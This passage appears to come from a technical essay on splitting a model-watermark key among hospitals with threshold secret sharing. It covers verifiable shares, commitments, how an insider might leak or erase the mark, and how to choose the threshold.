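| 3 | r₁ − 2r₂ + 2r₄ − r₅ | 95 |
| 4 | 3r₁ − 8r₂ + 6r₃ − r₅ | 89 |
| 5 | r₁ − 3r₂ + 3r₃ − r₄ | 94 |

Only the numbers without hospital 2 fit. Their parabola gives the total 14 and also shows that hospital 2 should have reported 14.

To detect up to e false values, t + e values are enough, and t + 2e are enough to correct them. If e of the t + 2e values are false, the true polynomial still fits the other t + e. Two different polynomials of degree at most t − 1 agree in at most t − 1 places, so a wrong polynomial can fit at most t − 1 honest values and e false ones, one fewer than the true polynomial fits. Reed–Solomon codes use the same principle to correct errors in reading scratched compact discs. Trying every subset is impractical in a large group,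 but the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm finds the errors by solving linear equations. With 128 parties and a threshold of 65, it can correct up to 31 false values.

With five hospitals and a threshold of three, the method can correct one false number, but two hospitals that lie together can make an honest one look like the liar. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 lower their numbers by 6 and 2, to 45 and 12. Their numbers then fit one parabola with the honest numbers from hospitals 3 and 4, which gives a total of 2 and makes hospital 5's honest 41 look false. They can do this without knowing anyone else's number. Correcting two false numbers at a threshold of three takes seven hospitals.

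These tests need the separate partial results. Bakr and colleagues have the coalition add up the weighted results by secure aggregation, which would hide each hospital's partial result, including any false one. Since the partial results reveal nothing about the key beyond what the total does, the hospitals can exchange them openly and keep them on file. If someone disputes a three-hospital check a year later, a fourth hospital can run the same model and see whether its partial result fits those on file. A mismatch may also arise because a hospital rounded the model's weights differently.

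### A dealer who hands out bad shares

A hospital can also report a wrong number because the dealer gave it a wrong share. Suppose the dealer gives hospital 5 the share 22 instead of 21 for the first key entry. Training looks normal, because hospital 5's coefficient in the full group is 1, so the key entry only moves from 5 to 6. Nobody would notice a change of one unit in a real system, where a unit is 1/65,536. But when hospitals 1, 2 and 5 run a check, hospital 5's coefficient is 1/6, or 81 modulo 97. Its partial result is 45 instead of 41, and the total is 47 instead of 14. If all five hospitals run the check, hospital 5 appears to be lying.

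*Proof in a Bottle* (Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates, 2026) uses the term "split-brain" for a failure in which different groups that each meet the threshold recover different secrets. Verifiable secret sharing, which Benny Chor and three colleagues introduced in 1985, prevents this failure by letting each party test its share without learning the secret.

In Paul Feldman's version, from 1987, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial by using the coefficient as an exponent. With the powers of 16 modulo 389 from the earlier example, the commitments for 5 + 17x + 5x² are

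16⁵ = 221, 16¹⁷ = 370 and 16⁵ = 221.

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so anyone can use the commitments to calculate what 16 to the power of a hospital's share should be. For hospital 1, 221 × 370 × 221 is 175 modulo 389, which matches 16²⁷. For hospital 5, the commitments give 221 × 370⁵ × 221²⁵ = 5. With the false share, hospital 5 gets 16²² = 80 instead of 5, so it can complain before training begins.

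### Why Feldman's commitments would reveal the key

The first commitment is 16 to the power of the key entry. In a group with about 2²⁵² elements, nobody can recover a random exponent from such a number, but a watermark key entry coded with a scale of 65,536 and limited to values between −6 and 6 has only 786,433 possible values. An attacker can calculate the commitment for each value in less than a minute in total, then look up all 11 million key entries in that table, so the key would be public before training starts.

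Torben Pedersen's 1991 version includes a random number in each commitment. The dealer commits to a coefficient a with a random number r by publishing gᵃ × hʳ, where g and h are two public elements of the group. With g = 16, h = 81 and r = 30, the commitment to the key entry 5 is 236. The entry 7 with the random number 1 also gives 236, and every other possible entry has exactly one random number that gives 236. An attacker therefore learns nothing about the entry from the commitment, however much computing power they have.

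The dealer gives each hospital i its share y and a matching share R of the random numbers. The hospital then checks that

g^y × h^R = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²),

where C₀, C₁ and C₂ are the commitments to the three coefficients.

A dealer who knows which power of g equals h can open a Pedersen commitment to any value, which is not possible with Feldman's, and can hand out inconsistent shares that all pass the check. In the small example this power is easy to find (81 is 16⁷⁷), and quantum computers could find it in large groups too. Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates point out that the ability to find such powers would let someone forge shares in a Pedersen scheme but not learn the secret, whereas in Feldman's scheme it would expose the secret.

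One proposal is to publish a hash of every share on a public ledger while the commitments are still sound, so that later forgeries do not match. Its authors' company licenses the method. The method works only if the ledger stays secure against quantum computers. Each hash also needs a secret random salt. Without one, two hospitals could recover a key entry by calculating what hospital 3's share would be for each possible value and comparing its hash with the published one. For 11 million entries this takes about 9 trillion hashes, which a modern graphics card can calculate in under an hour.

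### What checking the shares costs

The prime 2⁶¹ − 1 is large enough for the watermark test but too small for either kind of commitment. The group must have as many elements as the field, and in a group of that size an ordinary computer can find any exponent in about 1.5 billion steps, which takes a few minutes. The hospitals would need a prime of about 252 bits, so every number would take up 32 bytes instead of 8.

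For 11 million weights and a threshold of three, the dealer publishes 33 million Pedersen commitments, about 1.1 gigabytes. Each hospital also receives two lists of 350 megabytes, one with its shares and one with the matching shares of the random numbers. Its total download is about 1.8 gigabytes, 20 times as much as without verification. At 20 microseconds for each exponentiation, typical for a fast library on one processor core, the dealer needs about 22 minutes and each hospital about eight. This is a small burden for a step done only once. For a language model with 70 billion weights, each hospital would download 11 terabytes, and the dealer would need about three months on one core.

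The hospitals would also upload more data during training if they used the larger field in every round. Each would upload 350 megabytes per round, or 106 gigabytes over 300 rounds instead of 26. The dealer could instead share the same key twice, in the small field for training and in the large one for checks. The hospitals could check that both sets of shares encode the same key by testing a list of random weights with each set and comparing the totals.

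A different form of Pedersen's commitment covers a whole list at once, using a separate public element for each weight. The dealer then publishes only three 32-byte commitments, and each hospital checks all 11 million shares with a single equation, which takes minutes.

All the hospitals must see the same commitments, or a dealer could send each hospital a different set that matches that hospital's bad share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EByFTVeS*, describe this problem in joint training, where every participant repeatedly acts as a dealer for its own model parameters. Publishing everything through a fault-tolerant ledger helps, but they found that a dealer could still wait to see the others' contributions and then supply tailored shares. Their fix counts only shares that arrive within an agreed time window. The ledger protocol they build on tolerates f faulty members out of at least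 3f + 1, so a group of five could tolerate one. For a key that a dealer shares once, the hospitals can compare a hash of the commitments by telephone instead.

Under the standard procedure, a hospital whose share fails the test complains, and the dealer publishes the disputed share. Any two other hospitals could then use it with their own shares to rebuild the key. Before training starts, it is better to discard the key and begin again, perhaps with another dealer.

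In distributed key generation, every hospital acts as the dealer for its own contribution, so each must publish commitments and check those of the other four. Multiplying the commitments to the five contributions gives a commitment to the key, though nobody has seen the key itself. Verification shows that the shares are consistent but not that a dealer has deleted the key.

### The commitment published at setup

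The accused company also needs protection against the hospitals, which could invent a key after seeing its model. They could add a small multiple of the company's weights to a list of random numbers, so that the resulting key has a correlation of 0.1 with the weights. The key would look like any other list of random numbers, but the innocent model would score about 10, given the standard deviation of about 0.01 that Bakr and colleagues measured.

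For this reason, the dealer in Bakr and colleagues' system publishes a commitment to the key, along with a random number, before deleting the key. Nobody can later open the commitment to a different key, a property Adi and colleagues also use to stop owners from claiming arbitrary models. Since the random number is public, the commitment hides the key only because nobody can guess all 11 million entries at once. It must therefore cover the whole list, because single entries could be guessed.

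The date of the commitment matters as much as its content, because the commitment has to be older than the suspect model. A notary, a newspaper or a public ledger can establish the date. Bakr and colleagues' dealer-free procedure publishes the random number but no commitment, so a group that uses it as written cannot show a court when its key was created.

Checking the commitment requires the whole key. Bakr and colleagues make this an optional last step of a check, in which the coalition rebuilds the key and compares it with the commitment. Everyone present then has the whole key, which the divided check was meant to prevent. If the hospitals skip the step, the judge sees three partial results and a total but has no evidence that they came from the committed key, since 51, 12 and 0 look as plausible as 51, 14 and 0. Results from all five hospitals would not help if all five were lying, because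 they could choose any parabola.

### Showing that the committed key gave the total

Pedersen's commitments can close this gap without exposing the key. Suppose the dealer commits to the key entries 5 and −3 with the random numbers 30 and 10, which gives 236 and 245. For the suspect weights (4, 2), anyone can calculate

236⁴ × 245² = 175 (modulo 389).

This is a commitment to the total, because raising a commitment to a power multiplies the number inside it, and multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them. Any three hospitals can recover the total, 14, from their shares of the key, and 4 × 30 + 2 × 10 = 140, or 43 modulo 97, from their shares of the random numbers. They give 14 and 43 to the judge, who checks that 16¹⁴ × 81⁴³ is also 175. In a large group, the hospitals could not find a matching pair for any other total.

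The judge needs the suspect model and the commitments to the key entries, which take up about 350 megabytes for 11 million weights. The calculation takes about a minute on one core, and the judge learns nothing about the key beyond the total. The same calculation with the commitments to one hospital's shares tests that hospital's partial result, so three hospitals can identify a liar without a fourth.

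With the short commitments that cover a whole list, each hospital can prove its own partial result without the others' shares, using a known protocol for weighted sums. Each proof is less than two kilobytes. The judge combines the three proven results with the Lagrange coefficients.

None of this shows that the key's entries have the right size. The test assumes that they have a standard deviation of 1. If a group committed to entries ten times too large, the scores of unmarked models would spread ten times as widely, and about a third of them would reach 4. A judge can guard against this by having the hospitals run the same check on a few unrelated models. If those pass as well, something is wrong with the key.

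### Zero-knowledge proofs of detection

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *FedZKP* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applies such proofs to jointly trained models. Each client generates a mathematical puzzle whose solution only it knows, and the server hashes all the puzzles together. The clients embed this hash in the model as a string of bits. To claim the model, a client shows that the bits match the hash, apart from a limited number of errors, and proves that it knows the solution to its own puzzle. Someone who doesn't know the solution can pass one round of the proof with probability 2/3, so the client repeats the proof until the chance of cheating successfully is negligible.

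The secret is the solution, while the mark and its position in the model are public, so anyone can try to overwrite the mark. Yang and colleagues rely on experiments in which removal attacks could not flip enough bits without harming the model. Each client proves its claim alone, which amounts to a threshold of one.

*ZKROWNN* also hides the mark. The owner proves that secret inputs, run through the first layer of a public model, produce a secret 32-bit string. But the owner chooses all the secrets, and no earlier commitment fixes them, so a dishonest owner could read a string from any model and declare it to be the mark. *ZKROWNN* rules this out by assuming that the owner follows the protocol.

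In *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025), the owner of a language model commits to a watermark key by publishing its hash in advance, and later proves how many favoured tokens a text contains. The paper replaces parts of the original watermarks with hash functions that suit such proofs, because common ones like SHA-256 work on single bits and take a lot of computation to prove. The proof must take the published hash as an input, because otherwise it would not show that the owner used the committed key.

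| System | What the proof covers | Fixed in advance by | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Knowledge of the secret behind a public mark | The hash in the model | 219 rounds for a cheating chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ | Same rounds |
| *ZKROWNN* | A secret mark in a small image network | Nothing | 11 or 45 seconds | 1 or 29 milliseconds |
| Duan and colleagues | The token count in a 2,000-token text | A hash of the key | About 30 or 175 seconds, including setup | Under 2 seconds |

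In each of these systems, one party holds everything it needs for the proof. Applying them to the hospitals' mark would take a lot of time and memory. If Bakr and colleagues' commitment used SHA-256, the proof would have to cover hashing the whole key, which is about 44 megabytes at four bytes per entry. That takes roughly 14 billion multiplications. *ZKROWNN*'s larger proof had about 2 million multiplications and took 45 seconds, so at the same speed the hospitals' proof would take more than three days. It would probably run out of memory first, since the 45-second proof already ran into memory limits on a machine with 128 gigabytes. Hash functions like those of Duan and colleagues would greatly reduce the work.

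Dividing the key also adds communication, because the parties have to exchange many messages to produce such a proof jointly from their shares. Pedersen's commitments suit the hospitals better because the hospitals' test is a weighted sum, which can be checked against the commitments without a joint proof.

### A signed record of the setup

Luan and colleagues address the problem for marked text by having the provider publish a signed setup record before it uses the key. The record contains the public key and specifies how the detector splits text into tokens, how it treats repeated sequences, and which statistical test and pass mark it applies. It also names the system whose output the provider promises to mark. The organisation that checks a text keeps the provider's answers, the proofs and its own random numbers. A later reviewer who has the text can then verify the signature, confirm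 that the questions sent to the provider match the text, check the proofs and recount the favoured sequences, without the secret key or the provider's help.

The proofs take little computation because the key is a single number, and VOW's key is also easier to divide than the key for the hospitals' mark. It is uniformly random among about 2²⁵² values, so nobody can find it by trial, and Feldman's commitments are safe. The first commitment is the public key already in the record. For a threshold of three, the provider would add two more commitments of 32 bytes each. Anyone could then calculate a public key for each key holder and check that holder's answers. A single provider can stop a check by refusing to answer, but with five holders and a threshold of three, the check could go ahead even if any two of them refused.

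*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also uses signed records for text. Its detector compares a text only with short messages that the provider has signed and entered in a registry, so nobody can invent a matching message afterwards. It accepted at least 96.7% of marked texts under eight kinds of editing and none of the unmarked ones. But the tests used only 30 prompts per configuration, so they could easily have missed a false-positive rate of several per cent.

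A signed record would also help the hospitals. Besides the commitment, it should fix the order of the weights, the scale and prime, the pass mark, and the formula for the score. The formula needs particular care because a single cosine over all the weights and an average of 62 cosines can give quite different scores for the same model. If the hospitals could choose between the two formulas during a dispute, they would get two chances to pass.

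Luan and colleagues warn of a similar problem when there are several records, because someone could test a text against all of them and report only the one that passes. If a group had committed to 20,000 keys, there would be a 47% chance that an unmarked model would reach a z-score of 4 on at least one of them. A court should therefore ask how many keys the group has committed to, and raise the pass mark accordingly.

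## What fewer than t parties can still learn or remove

Shamir's proof covers only the shares. Each hospital also has a full copy of the model, a copy from every round of training, the results of past checks and its own X-rays. With these it may recognise a stolen copy without the key, learn something about the key, or remove the mark without knowing anything about the key.

### Recognising a copy without the key

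Every hospital has the finished model, so any one of them can compare it with the company's model weight by weight. Fine-tuning usually leaves the weights close to where they started. Even if it moved the weight vector by 30% of its length in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the original and the copy would still be 0.96. The secret key has a cosine of only about 0.1 with a marked model that scores 10. Comparing a suspected copy with the hospital's own model is therefore a far more sensitive test than using the key.

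To interpret such a cosine, the hospital has to know how similar unrelated models are. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Shuffling the units together with their connections doesn't change the network's answers, and ordinary training favours no particular order. If two models are unrelated, the first should therefore be no more similar to the second than shuffled copies of the first are. The simplest test shuffles the first model 99 times and compares each copy with the second model. If the unshuffled model is closer than all 99 copies, the p-value, meaning the chance of such a result with unrelated models, is 0.01. A faster test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures whether the paired units are in the same order.

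They tried this on 21 language models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B (210 pairs). The faster test gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Llama 2 received. The test also did not flag two models that shared their training data but started from different random weights. The p-value's validity depends only on how the tester trained its own model, not on what the other developer did.

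Other ways of comparing models are less dependable. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a fingerprint, calculated from the weights alone, that recognised 90% of related pairs but also matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared the internal activity of seven unrelated language models and found similarities between 0.61 and 0.80, although an earlier method treats models as unrelated only when the value is below 0.5. One model resembled an unrelated model slightly more than it resembled its own instruction-tuned version. They also note that comparing weights becomes less reliable after long retraining or after a thief removes whole units.

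Sometimes a single party can test a suspect model without its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives language model developers a test that uses a record of the training data and its order. The test can run on part of the record, so a member of a group that had trained a language model could probably use its own part. The test needs a lot of text from the suspect model.

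Bakr and colleagues say their method lets the group, but no individual participant, verify ownership. This is true of the keyed test, but one hospital can find out on its own whether the company's model is a copy. The threshold controls the use of the mark as evidence.

Suppose hospital 1 goes to court alone and shows that its model and the company's are closely related. The company can reply that the hospital copied from it, because similarity doesn't show who copied whom. Hospital 1 could rebut this if it had published a dated hash of its model before the company's tool appeared. Publishing a hash needs no key and costs almost nothing, so a group that only wants to prove it came first may not need a watermark.

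The keyed test is more useful when both sides started from the same public model, as developers of language models often do. In that case, a direct comparison would show a relationship even if the company had copied nothing from the hospitals. The public model does not contain the hospitals' mark, so a high z-score on the keyed test points to the hospitals' training. The test also lets the hospitals keep their own model confidential, since the judge needs only the suspect model and the commitments.

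If the company adds its own mark and claims the model, the hospitals' copies are still useful as evidence. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* points out that the stolen model then contains both marks, while the real owner can produce a version with only the original one. The company has no version with only its own mark. Any hospital can supply its copy, but under the threshold it takes three hospitals to show that the copy carries the original mark.

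### Traces of the key in the checkpoints

Each round of training adds S/K times the key to the shared model, always in the same direction. The hospitals see the model before and after every round, and they know S. The ordinary updates vary from round to round, so someone who adds up the changes over many rounds can expect the key to stand out more and more.

A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that the part of each ordinary update that a hospital cannot predict is independent noise, and that the push towards the key is q times as large as this noise. After R rounds the pushes have grown by a factor of R but the noise only by √R. The accumulated change then has a correlation with the key of

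ρ = q√R / √(1 + q²R).

Someone who uses an estimate of this quality to erase the mark has to change the model 1/ρ times as much as the mark did. The following figures are for 300 rounds.

| Push relative to noise (q) | Correlation with the key | Change needed, relative to the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| 0.025 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.2 |

When Bakr and colleagues embedded the mark at four times the recommended strength, the classifiers lost 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. A thief might therefore accept a change 2.5 times the size of the mark. However, a change made after training could do more harm, because the network can no longer adapt to it.

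The rule for the mark's strength limits how much a hospital can learn about the key. It makes each push roughly proportional to the square of the update's size. The evidence about the key adds up as the sum of (push/noise)², which, for a fixed total push, is smallest when each push is proportional to the square of the noise. So if the noise is proportional to the update, the rule spreads the mark over the rounds in the way that reveals least about the key. The best estimate of the key is then the final model minus the starting model, so a hospital that kept all 300 checkpoints would know no more about the key than one that kept only the first and last. Bakr and colleagues explain the rule's running average as a way to stabilise the embedding, so this protection may be a lucky side effect.

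In real training, successive updates resemble one another, so the noise cancels more slowly than in this model. But a hospital knows its own update in every round, and that update resembles the others', so the hospital can predict part of the noise.

In the dealer-free version, a hospital can combine the checkpoints with its own contribution to the key. In a group of five, that contribution alone has a correlation of 0.45 with the key. If the checkpoints alone gave a correlation of 0.40, the two together would give about 0.55.

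Bakr and colleagues tested one attack of this kind. The attacker, a former participant, accumulates the gradients (the directions in which training pushed the weights) into an estimated key τ′, and then fine-tunes the model to minimise

(1 − α) L + α ‖τ′‖₁,

where L is the ordinary training loss, ‖τ′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the estimate, and α, between 0.1 and 0.7, sets the balance between them. As printed in the February 2026 version, the second term does not depend on the weights. If the estimate stays fixed, that term is a constant and fine-tuning cannot reduce it. The factor 1 − α would hardly matter either, because the optimiser they used, AdamW, largely ignores the overall scale of the loss. The attack would then be ordinary fine-tuning.

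But it worked better than ordinary fine-tuning in their experiments, and they elsewhere say it reduces the model's alignment with the estimate. Their program must therefore have used a term that does depend on the weights. They do not report how close the estimate came to the real key, so the experiment does not show how much the checkpoints reveal. They acknowledge that they have no lower bound on how hard the key is to estimate and that stronger attacks may exist.

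*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* proves such a bound for a similar mark. The theorem assumes that the owner has added Gaussian noise to n of the model's parameters, and that the attacker's best guess about the original values is centred on the marked ones, so the attacker doesn't know in which direction the originals lie. Embedding the mark takes a change of length about √n, but removing it takes one of order n/√(log n). For 50,000 parameters, the change needed to remove the mark is roughly 70 times as large as the mark itself, ignoring constants. In the paper's experiments, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when it also reduced the text's quality score to 0 out of 100.

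The theorem assumes that an attacker's best guess about the unmarked weights is centred on the marked ones. This is reasonable for a stranger who has only the finished model, but not for a hospital that took part in the training, which has the starting model, every checkpoint and its own trained version from each round. The theorem therefore does not cover the insiders whom the threshold is meant to restrain.

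### What repeated checks give away

Each check tells everyone who takes part one weighted sum of the key's entries. In the running example, the check on the weights (4, 2) gave 14. A second check on the weights (1, 1) would give 2. The hospitals would then know that

4a + 2b = 14 and a + b = 2,

and the only solution is the key, a = 5 and b = −3. A key with d entries takes d such equations, but an estimate becomes useful earlier. After m checks on unrelated models, the best estimate of the key has a correlation of about √(m/d) with it. For 11 million weights this gives the following figures.

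| Checks | Correlation with the key | Change needed to erase the mark, relative to the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 105 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

Bakr and colleagues state that a check reveals only the z-score and that a group can therefore check many models with the same key. Anyone with the suspect model can convert the z-score into the total, or the total into the z-score. Their claim still holds for honest use, because a group that tested a thousand real suspect models would learn almost nothing that helps to remove the mark.

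The claim fails if a member can choose what the group tests. A "model" whose weights are all zero except one would reveal the matching entry of the key. The other hospitals would probably notice such a file, but checking that it is a working classifier would not protect them. If two working models differ in a single weight, the difference between their totals reveals the same entry. A hospital could do this with the help of two others that believed they were checking for theft.

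The number of checks a hospital would need depends on the formula for the score. The figures in the table assume one cosine over all the weights. Bakr and colleagues probably averaged one cosine for each of ResNet-18's 62 arrays of weights, and 41 of these together hold fewer than 10,000 numbers, less than a thousandth of the network. A hospital that chose the models could learn all the key entries for these 41 arrays in about 10,000 checks. It could then bring a score of 10 down to 4 by changing each one by about 9% of its length. Nobody appears to have tested how much accuracy the model would lose. The hospitals can avoid the problem by leaving the small arrays out of the test.

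Colleagues who received 10,000 requests by telephone would become suspicious, but an automated server would answer them all. The hospitals should therefore test only files that reached them from outside, such as a court exhibit or a product on the market. They should also record a hash of each file with the reason for the check, and agree on a maximum number of checks per year.

They could also reveal only whether a model passes. They would have to jointly compare the hidden total with the pass mark, and the judge could no longer verify the total against the commitments. This would also give only limited protection against a patient insider. Once the insider has a model whose total is almost exactly at the pass mark, whether each small change to it passes or fails depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the key. Over many checks, these signs are about 64% as informative as the exact totals,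 so the insider needs only about 1.6 times as many checks.

Pass-or-fail answers look safer in experiments with watermarked text. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, attackers changed up to 10% of the words in texts with a common type of watermark. They removed the watermark from 1.5% of the texts without access to a detector, 1.6% with a detector that answered only yes or no, and 72% with one that gave a score for every token. An overall p-value helped nearly as much as the token scores, since an attacker can change one word and see how the p-value moves. But the attackers with yes-or-no answers used them only to decide when to stop editing. A network's weights are also easier to probe than a text, because a thief can change them by tiny amounts and in millions of independent directions.

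The same paper proposes dividing a text's mark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one. Someone who uses the public detector to tamper with a text changes only half of the signal, and the provider can detect the imbalance. The hospitals could adapt this by embedding two marks, dividing each key separately, and using the first mark for routine checks. If an insider learned the first key through repeated checks and erased its mark, the second would remain. Together the two marks would change the weights about 1.4 times as much as one. Someone who worked from the checkpoints could still erase both marks, however, because both would shift the weights in every round and an estimate of the combined shift would be enough to remove them.

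### Removing the mark without the key

Bakr and colleagues also tried to remove the mark without estimating the key. They used models that 32 clients had trained at the recommended strength, c = 0.025, and gave the attacker between 1% and 20% of the training data. On CIFAR-100, 1% is about four images per category. The scores and the accuracies after an attack in this table are approximate because the paper shows them as plots. The three values in a cell are for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

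| Attack | z-score afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11, 15 and 17 | 87.9%, 61.3% and 53.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 1–20% of the data | Above 4 | As low as 65%, 30% and 35% |
| Adaptive fine-tuning with an estimated key | Below 4 in some runs | As low as 65%, 30% and 25%; very poor wherever z fell below 4 |
| Removing 30–90% of the weights | Falls gradually, stays above 4 | Clearly lower |
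| Distillation with 20% of the data | Below 4 | Can approach the original |
| Distillation with less data | Below 4 | Poor |

The fine-tuning was a severe test. The attacker trained for 100 passes over the available data, at the same learning rate the clients had used to train the network from scratch. With 20% of the data, this takes about 6,300 steps, slightly more than each client took during the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in directions unrelated to the key, so it weakens the mark without cancelling it. A careful thief would use a lower learning rate, which should preserve more of the accuracy but also more of the mark.

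The adaptive attack pushed the score below 4, although the abstract and the project page state that the mark stays above the threshold. The appendix states more precisely that whenever the score fell that far, the model had also lost a lot of accuracy.

Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits (quantization) hardly changed the z-score, because the rounding errors mostly cancel, as they do when the hospitals round the key. Developers often round weights to make models smaller and faster, so an honest-looking product may well contain a rounded copy.

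Pruning, which removes weights, reduces the score more. If a thief deleted a random nine tenths of the weights, the cosine with the key would fall to about a third of its value (√0.1). Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights and keeps the largest, which carry more of the mark. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest tenth makes up 44% of the sum of squares, and the cosine falls only to about two thirds of its value. A score of 11 would become roughly 7, which fits the finding that the mark survived. Bakr and colleagues tested the models directly after pruning, without the retraining a thief would normally do to recover a heavily pruned network's accuracy.

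Distillation was the only attack that reliably removed the mark. The attacker trains a new network for 100 passes over the data, half on the correct labels and half on imitating the marked model's answers. Comparing weights directly also fails against such a network, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

Bakr and colleagues regard the need for data as the main obstacle to distillation, because distillation did not produce a good model with less than 20% of the training set. This gives some protection in a group of 32 clients, where each holds about 3% of the data. But five hospitals with equal amounts of data hold 20% each, and two that cooperate hold 40%. Any single hospital could therefore plausibly produce an unmarked model of similar quality, whatever the threshold. The attack also takes a lot of computing because it trains a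 network from scratch, but a hospital that took part in the original training has the equipment for that.

Rearranging a network's weights without changing its behaviour can defeat any check that compares weights position by position, including the hospitals' keyed test. Bakr and colleagues did not include this attack in their removal tests. Two designs from 2025 address it for language models. In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, Luan, Wei and colleagues use the order of the weights as the mark. They encode an identifier with a Reed–Solomon code, which can also find false partial results, and store it as a series of reorderings. One small Llama model has room for 33 reorderings. A three-symbol identifier would survive if a thief scrambled up to 15 of them, and heavier scrambling would usually be recognisable as tampering.

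Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, build their watermark from products of weight matrices that such changes don't alter. Before they look for the watermark, they restore the original order by matching each part of the suspect model with the most similar part of the unmarked original. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues use a similar matching step in a second test. That test gives no exact p-values, but it recognised every related pair of models they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. *FNF* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the behaviour of groups of neurons. This fingerprint also recognised models after reordering and rescaling.

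The hospitals can use the matching step, because each of them has the original model and the step needs no key. They would first put the suspect model's weights back in order and then run the keyed test with their shares. But matching makes even an unrelated model slightly more similar to the hospitals' own model, which contains the mark. If matching gave an unrelated model a cosine of 0.1 with a marked model that scores 10, the unrelated model's score would rise by about 1 on average. The hospitals would therefore have to calibrate the z-score with unmarked models that have gone through the same matching.

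## Choosing t and looking after the shares

The dealer needs to know t before creating the shares. Raising t makes collusion harder because more parties have to join in, but it also reduces how many members can lose their shares or fail to answer before the group can no longer use the key. Bakr and colleagues use the example of five hospitals with t = 3, since no hospital can claim the model or remove the mark alone, and any majority can run the test.

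### Lost and stolen shares

Suppose each hospital has a probability of 0.1 of losing its share while the model is in use, independently of the others. The chance that at least three shares remain is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991.

If a thief instead steals each share with probability 0.1, the chance of getting three or more is 0.009. The table below gives the chance of stealing enough shares for other thresholds. Its last two columns show how many false partial results the hospitals can handle in a check if all five take part.

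| t | Enough shares remain | A thief gets enough shares | False results they can detect | False results they can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.081 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.919 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |

With t = 3, the group is equally well protected against loss and theft, because it takes three lost shares to destroy the key and three stolen shares to expose it. If one danger is smaller, the best threshold changes. For example, if good backups cut the chance of losing a share to 0.01, then at t = 4 the hospitals would lose the key with probability 0.001, and a thief would get it with probability 0.0005. That is better than t = 3, where the risk of theft stays at 0.009. But each backup also adds a copy that a thief could steal.

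Theft of the key does more harm than its loss. A thief can erase or forge the mark, but hospitals that have lost the key can still compare a suspect model with their own copies.

These figures hold only if the hospitals fail independently. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 share an IT department, so that a thief gets both their shares with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets neither. The chance of a thief getting three or more shares rises from 0.009 to 0.028, because a thief with both shares needs to break into only one other hospital. Raising t to 4 would cut the chance of theft to 0.003, but a single failure in the shared department would then destroy the key, and the chance of losing it would be 0.125. If all five hospitals keep their shares with the same cloud company, one failure there can lose or expose everything, whatever the threshold. A merger between two hospitals has a similar effect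 to a shared department, since the new owner holds two shares.

### Attendance and spare parties

Attendance at training rounds also limits how high t can be. In the system of Bakr and colleagues, a round with fewer than t parties goes ahead without the mark. If each of the five hospitals attends 90% of the rounds, about 1% of rounds have no mark at t = 3, 8% at t = 4 and 41% at t = 5. The hospitals could accept t = 4, because losing 8% of the marked rounds would weaken the mark only slightly.

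The limit on t is much stricter for large groups that train with only a few members in each round. If 10 of 128 parties train at a time, t cannot exceed 10, or no round would carry the mark. Ten colluding parties, about 8% of the group, could then rebuild the key. The group can avoid this by adding the key after the upload, as described for dropouts in training, because the parties who respond then need not have trained in the same round.

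Checks need spare parties too. If the group wants to withstand c colluders, a absent members and e members who report false results, it needs t to be at least c + 1 and

K ≥ c + 1 + a + 2e.

To withstand two colluders and correct one false result, the group needs answers from five hospitals, so it needs six members if one may be absent. If each hospital proves its partial result correct against the published commitments, each false result requires only one extra answer instead of two, and five members are enough even with one absent.

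### Unequal contributors

Hospital 1 may have supplied a third of the X-rays and want a bigger say. The simplest solution is to give it two shares, at points 1 and 6, and the others one each. With a threshold of four out of six shares, hospital 1 needs two other hospitals to run a check, and the other four can run one without it. Hospital 1 can add up its two Lagrange-weighted shares before each upload, so it sends no more data in training than the others. However, the loss or theft of its share file affects two shares instead of one.

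Each party's storage grows with its weight, which becomes a burden when weights differ by a factor of hundreds, as they do among the owners of a cryptocurrency. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) builds on a method that uses remainders instead of points on a curve. The dealer hides the secret in a much larger number, divides that number by a different prime for each party, and gives each party its remainder. Heavier parties get longer primes, so their remainders carry more information. Shehata and colleagues add a proof that the dealer calculated the remainders correctly. They estimate that, for Ethereum, their scheme needs up to 20 times less communication than unweighted verifiable schemes.

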